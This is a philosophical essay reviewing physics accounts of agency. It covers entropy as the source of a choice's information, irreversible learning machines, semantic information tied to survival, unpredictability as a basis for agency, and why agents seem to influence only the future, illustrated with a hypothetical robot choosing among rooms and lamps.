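When a robot picks one of eight rooms to enter, it produces log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. In *Agency in Physics*, Rovelli (2020) asks where these bits come from if the robot only follows physical laws, and why its choice affects the future but not the past.

Rovelli's answer starts from what a description leaves out. A gas gets hotter when something compresses it, whether a person pushes a piston or the wind drives air down a mountainside. A physicist studying the gas can treat the person and the wind as agents because she doesn't ask what made them move. Similarly, a description of the robot that leaves out the exact state of its circuits is compatible with several futures, and the missing details determine which one happens.

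His argument then runs as follows:

- The elementary laws work equally well in both directions of time, so only the growth of entropy can explain why choices open up different futures rather than different pasts.
- Choosing among N alternatives produces log₂ N bits of information.
- This information has to come from somewhere, and the only available source is an increase in entropy.
- So an agent can choose only where entropy can still increase, and the increase limits how many bits its choice can produce.

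Rovelli illustrates this with a hot body, the "agent", in a colder world made of N parts. Occasionally the agent touches one part at random and passes on heat Q. For a while that part is warmer than the others, so the contact has singled out one of N alternatives. If the agent has temperature T₁ and the world T₂, entropy rises by Q/T₂ − Q/T₁. With an agent at 310 kelvin and a world at 300, each bit requires at least 9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules of heat, about 31 times Landauer's bound. If both have the same temperature, no amount of heat is enough.

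Rovelli treats memory as the same process as action, except that the world leaves a trace on the agent instead of the agent leaving one on the world. Neither action nor memory is possible once everything has reached the same temperature.

The premise that information must come from an increase in entropy is open to doubt. Sliding a partition into a box with one molecule traps the molecule on one side or the other. This settles a yes-or-no variable, ideally without giving off heat or raising total entropy. But a robot needs a blank memory to record the result, and a blank memory is itself a form of low entropy. Agents therefore seem to need low entropy in some form, even if Rovelli's exact limit doesn't hold for every choice.

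The limit covers only choices that a large-scale description cannot predict. As Rovelli notes, if the rules of a chess program fully determine its next move, such a description predicts the move, so the choice itself requires no increase in entropy.

Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, object that Rovelli's notion of agency covers any interacting system, so they see no reason to speak of agency instead of interaction. A hot stone that rolls into a snowdrift and melts one patch of snow resembles the agent in Rovelli's model. Barzegar and colleagues require an agent to organise information about its surroundings into a model and use that model in later interactions, but they accept that even a single electron could in principle qualify if it sorted its interactions by position and spin.

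Rovelli can reply that he distinguishes several kinds of agent. A meteorite that hits the Moon is an "external agent" only because we ignore where it came from. A person deciding whether to open a door is an "independent agent", whose internal workings are too complex for us to reconstruct. This distinction helps, but the hot body is supposed to model an independent agent, and it has no complex internal workings. The argument is more convincing as an account of what every agent needs than of what makes something an agent.

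### A machine that learns what its actions do

*Physical Grounds for Causal Perspectivalism* (Milburn, Shrapnel and Evans, 2023) describes a "causal agent" with sensors, actuators, a learning machine and an energy supply that keeps it out of equilibrium. A sensor stays in a low-energy state until the world does work on it. An actuator stays in a high-energy state, like a set mousetrap, until something releases it and it does work on the world. Both give off heat as they operate, so neither runs equally well in reverse. The agent can therefore act only towards the "thermodynamic future", the direction in which entropy grows, and learn only about the thermodynamic past.

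In the simplest example, a machine fires particles at a low hill. Slow particles roll back, while fast ones get over the hill and take their energy with them. At first the machine fires both kinds equally often. Each time a particle doesn't return, a feedback circuit reduces the probability of firing a fast one by a fixed fraction. If that fraction is a tenth, 20 losses reduce the probability from 50% to about 6%. The machine's settings now reflect the fact that slow particles come back from its surroundings and fast ones don't.

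Milburn and colleagues assume that the reversible laws of a closed system contain no causes. An agent discovers causes by acting and comparing the results with its predictions, and only an irreversible machine can do this. They conclude that causal relations are the settings such a machine has after learning.

They also claim that the machine learns because it has to save energy, since reducing errors reduces wasted energy. Their calculation doesn't fully support this. It covers a device with one yes-or-no output whose two states have different energies. In their formula, reducing errors lowers the average energy if the low-energy state is the right answer, but raises it if the high-energy state is. A robot could also save even more energy by switching itself off, without learning anything. Their description of agents as driven, irreversible machines doesn't depend on this claim.

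A more serious objection is that if causal relations are only settings, it is hard to see how an agent could be wrong about them. A robot may have learned that its switch turns on the caretaker's radio. Milburn and colleagues can answer that the robot's settings are wrong if they lead it to predict its sensor readings incorrectly. But if the switch also turns on a lamp in a locked room, the robot can miss that effect and still make only correct predictions.

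### Information that keeps a system going

Physical systems pick up information about each other whenever they interact. A rock's temperature carries information about the weather, but the rock doesn't need that information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, call information semantic if a system needs it to stay in existence. They argue that systems such as organisms have to maintain themselves, so staying in existence is their own goal rather than one a scientist assigns to them. Information that serves this goal is therefore meaningful for the system itself.

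Their test compares what happens with and without the information:

1. Divide the world into a system and its environment. Choose a period of time, and decide how likely each combination of starting states is.
2. Work out how well the system survives until the end of the period. Kolchinsky and Wolpert usually measure this by how low the entropy of the system's state is, since a system that falls apart can end up in many more arrangements than an intact one.
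3. Start again with the same kinds of systems and environments, but shuffle which system is in which environment. This destroys the information each system had about its own surroundings.
4. Compare the two results. The drop in survival is the value of the information.
5. Repeat the test with only part of the information scrambled. Find the version that destroys the most information without reducing survival. The information that remains is the semantic information.

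Rocks swapped between fields are just as intact a year later. A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm sea is about as strong after an hour as it would have been otherwise. But birds that have hidden food for the winter are more likely to die if they are moved to a strange forest, because they no longer know where any food is. The value of information can even be negative. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would do better if its information were scrambled.

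Suppose the robot's memory records which of eight rooms contains its charger, which takes three bits, and which of four stations the caretaker's radio is tuned to, which takes two. The robot has just enough power to try one room. Scrambling the station makes no difference, but if the charger's location is scrambled, the robot finds the charger only one time in eight. Three of its five bits are therefore semantic. (Entropy would be a poor measure of survival here, since a robot with a flat battery can stand in a corridor for years without falling apart. Kolchinsky and Wolpert allow other measures, such as whether the robot is still running.)

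The result depends heavily on the choices in the first step. Over an hour, the birds would do about as well in a strange forest as in their own. If the environments in the hurricane example included land, shuffling would put some hurricanes over land, where they would soon weaken. A hurricane's information about its surroundings could then seem valuable.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the system's boundary and the time period that maximize semantic information, and propose that this might even identify agents automatically. This would stop researchers from picking whichever boundary or period suited them, but they would still need a reason to think that the choices that maximize semantic information are the right ones.

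The focus on survival is harder to defend. A person who runs into a burning building to save a child uses information that may shorten their life, yet they are clearly acting as an agent. A researcher could replace survival with another measure, such as whether the child lives, but would then be assigning a goal from outside, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted to avoid. Their test identifies information that a system needs to survive, but an agent can also know how to control many lamps that it doesn't need for survival.

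### Does an agent have to be unpredictable?

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, argues that if an agent is autonomous, some questions about its behaviour are undecidable. Azadi defines an autonomous agent as one that has internal states that depend on more than its present input, uses them to generate actions, and exchanges information with its environment. Azadi claims that to achieve arbitrary goals, such an agent must be able to carry out any computation. No algorithm can answer every question about what a machine with that ability will eventually do.

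However, a thermostat fits the definition. It stores whether the heating is on, what it does at 20 degrees depends on that stored state, and it measures and changes the room's temperature. Yet anyone who knows how it works can predict what it will do. Under Azadi's own Lemma 1, questions about the behaviour of such finite machines are decidable.

The undecidability must come from requiring the agent to be able to achieve arbitrary goals, which no embedded agent can do. A finite robot could carry out any computation if it had unlimited paper to write on, but a finite building can't hold unlimited paper.

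*Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) locates agency in a gap between what a system anticipates and what happens. The system compresses its own microscopic state into a few large-scale variables, which guide what it does next. For example, a bacterium normally swims towards sugar. If the sugar becomes so concentrated that it upsets the bacterium's water balance, the outcome no longer matches what the bacterium's regulation anticipates, and the bacterium turns back. The paper also describes a second gap, between how the system works and an observer's model of it.

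A larger gap doesn't make a system more of an agent, since a system survives only if it keeps the gap within bounds. A thermostat also corrects a difference between a target and the actual temperature. Horibe and Suzuki distinguish organisms from such devices by where their goals come from. A bacterium's goals arise from its own regulation, while engineers choose the thermostat's. This distinction may be important, but it doesn't concern a failure of prediction.

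*Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (Clech, 2026) states a general objection to basing agency on unpredictability: "An expensive determination is still a determination." If a robot's program and circumstances determine that it will turn left, they do so even if nobody could work this out before it turns. Randomness doesn't solve the problem either. If the robot's path depends on a coin toss, the path is unpredictable, but the toss determines it rather than the robot.

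Agency in Clech's sense requires that nothing beforehand determines the choice. Compatibilists, who hold that an agent can be free even if determinism is true, don't require this. Many of them ask whether an action responds to the agent's own reasons, and Clech accepts that a determined action can meet this standard. By the same standard, agency doesn't require unpredictability either. A robot that always goes to its charger when its battery is low is easy to predict, but this doesn't reduce its control over where it goes.

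The best reply is computational sourcehood, an idea that Clech attributes to Krumm and Mueller. Earlier events may determine the robot's choice, but if predicting it requires reproducing the essential structure of the robot's computation, nobody can find out what the robot will choose without in effect carrying out its deliberation. This is a reason to regard the robot as the source of the choice. However, predicting a storm may also require simulating it, so this property cannot by itself distinguish agents from the weather.

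Limits on prediction may explain why a choice seems open to the agent making it. Wolpert showed that no inference device can infer its own conclusion, and Clech notes that Lloyd used related limits to explain the impression of free will. An agent could have that impression even if its choice were already determined.

### Why agents can't control the past

When one billiard ball hits another, we usually hold the second ball's velocity before the collision fixed and say that the collision changed its velocity afterwards. But the laws of mechanics work equally well in reverse. As Rovelli points out, if we hold the later velocity fixed instead, the collision makes a difference to the earlier one. The laws therefore don't explain why agents seem to influence only the future.

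The philosopher David Albert bases an explanation on the early universe, adding two assumptions to the laws of motion. One is the past hypothesis, that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. The other is a probability distribution over microscopic states, given what we know about the large-scale state.

Suppose there is a coffee stain on the floor at noon, and the robot is deciding whether to wave. Given the past hypothesis, it is overwhelmingly probable that somebody spilled coffee that morning. Without the hypothesis, the stain would be poor evidence of a spill, because it would more probably have formed by chance out of disorder. If everything else about the large-scale state at noon is kept the same, the stain is there whether or not the robot waves, so the spill is part of the past in both cases.

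There is no corresponding assumption that the universe will end in a state of low entropy, so traces at noon don't fix the afternoon in the same way. A small difference in the robot's circuits can make a large difference to what happens later. Rovelli gives a similar account, in which abundant traces fix the large-scale past but leave several large-scale futures open.

This explanation doesn't exclude all influence on the past, as Albert and the philosopher Adam Elga have accepted. If the laws are deterministic and reversible, a different state at noon must have come from a different state at every earlier time, at least in the positions of some molecules. Larger effects are possible too. Suppose a lamp was lit briefly last night, and the only remaining trace is the robot's decision to wave. If the robot had not made that decision and everything else were the same, the lamp would probably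 have been dark. By Albert's method of comparison, the robot then influences whether the lamp was lit.

In *Time, Flies, and Why We Can't Control the Past*, Alison Fernandes considers whether such influence over the past amounts to control. There is good reason to think it doesn't. Last night's light could bring the robot a reward this afternoon only through something that exists at noon, such as a note saying that the lamp was lit. But the note would be another trace of the light and would be there whether or not the robot waved, so the robot's decision would no longer make a difference to whether the lamp had been lit.

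The other reason is that the robot would have to choose to wave because it wanted the lamp to have been lit. Its decision would then depend on that wish and not on what happened last night, so the decision would no longer be a reliable trace of whether the lamp was lit. The robot would have influence without known control, as it does with the air molecules.

One might object that Albert gets this result by choosing to hold the coffee stain fixed while letting the decision vary. A defender can answer that an agent deciding what to do needs this comparison, because it already has its records of the morning but its decision is still open. But this answer relies on the agent's point of view, and a complete microscopic description of the building contains no distinction between what is recorded and what is still open.

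### A fact about the world or about the description

Barzegar and colleagues argue that whether something is an agent depends on how we describe it. An ant can be an agent, and in another context so can the whole anthill. An atom can count as an agent if we treat it as a system of particles, but not as a single thing without parts.

Influence also depends on the description. If the laws are deterministic and a description includes the robot's complete state, only one action is possible. The definition used so far requires at least two available actions with different results, so under that description the robot influences nothing. It influences the lamps only under a description that leaves its choice open.

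This doesn't make influence an illusion. Rovelli points out that physics is full of statements of the form "whenever this happens, that happens", and that such statements can replace talk of an agent's actions. For example, "the robot can light the lamp" becomes "if the switch goes up, the lamp lights". The second statement can be true whether a robot, a person or a falling book moves the switch, and even if nothing ever does.

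In Milburn and colleagues' account, causal relations depend on the agent's hardware. Machines of the same construction in the same environment learn the same relations, while a machine with different sensors and actuators may learn others. This is plausible as an account of what an agent can discover, but less so as an account of what exists. Suppose a robot's switch lights a lamp in a locked room where the robot has no camera. A person in the room can see the lamp come on, so the switch already affects the lamp before anyone gives the robot a camera there.

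The agent's construction can also make some variables more natural than others. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* proposes that two observations have the same meaning for a limited agent if it cannot tell them apart by their causes and effects. For a thermostat that turns off the heating at 21 degrees, 22 and 25 degrees are equivalent because it responds to both the same way. An observer might prefer to record the exact temperature, but the differences the thermostat responds to depend on how it is built, and an experiment can identify them.

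The full list of what an agent can influence is relative to a choice of agent, actions, variables and horizon, just as a train's speed is relative to the track or a passing car. Neither speed is the train's only true speed, but the driver can be wrong about either. Likewise, once the choice is fixed, whether the robot influences lamp 7 depends on the wiring, not on what the robot or anyone else believes.
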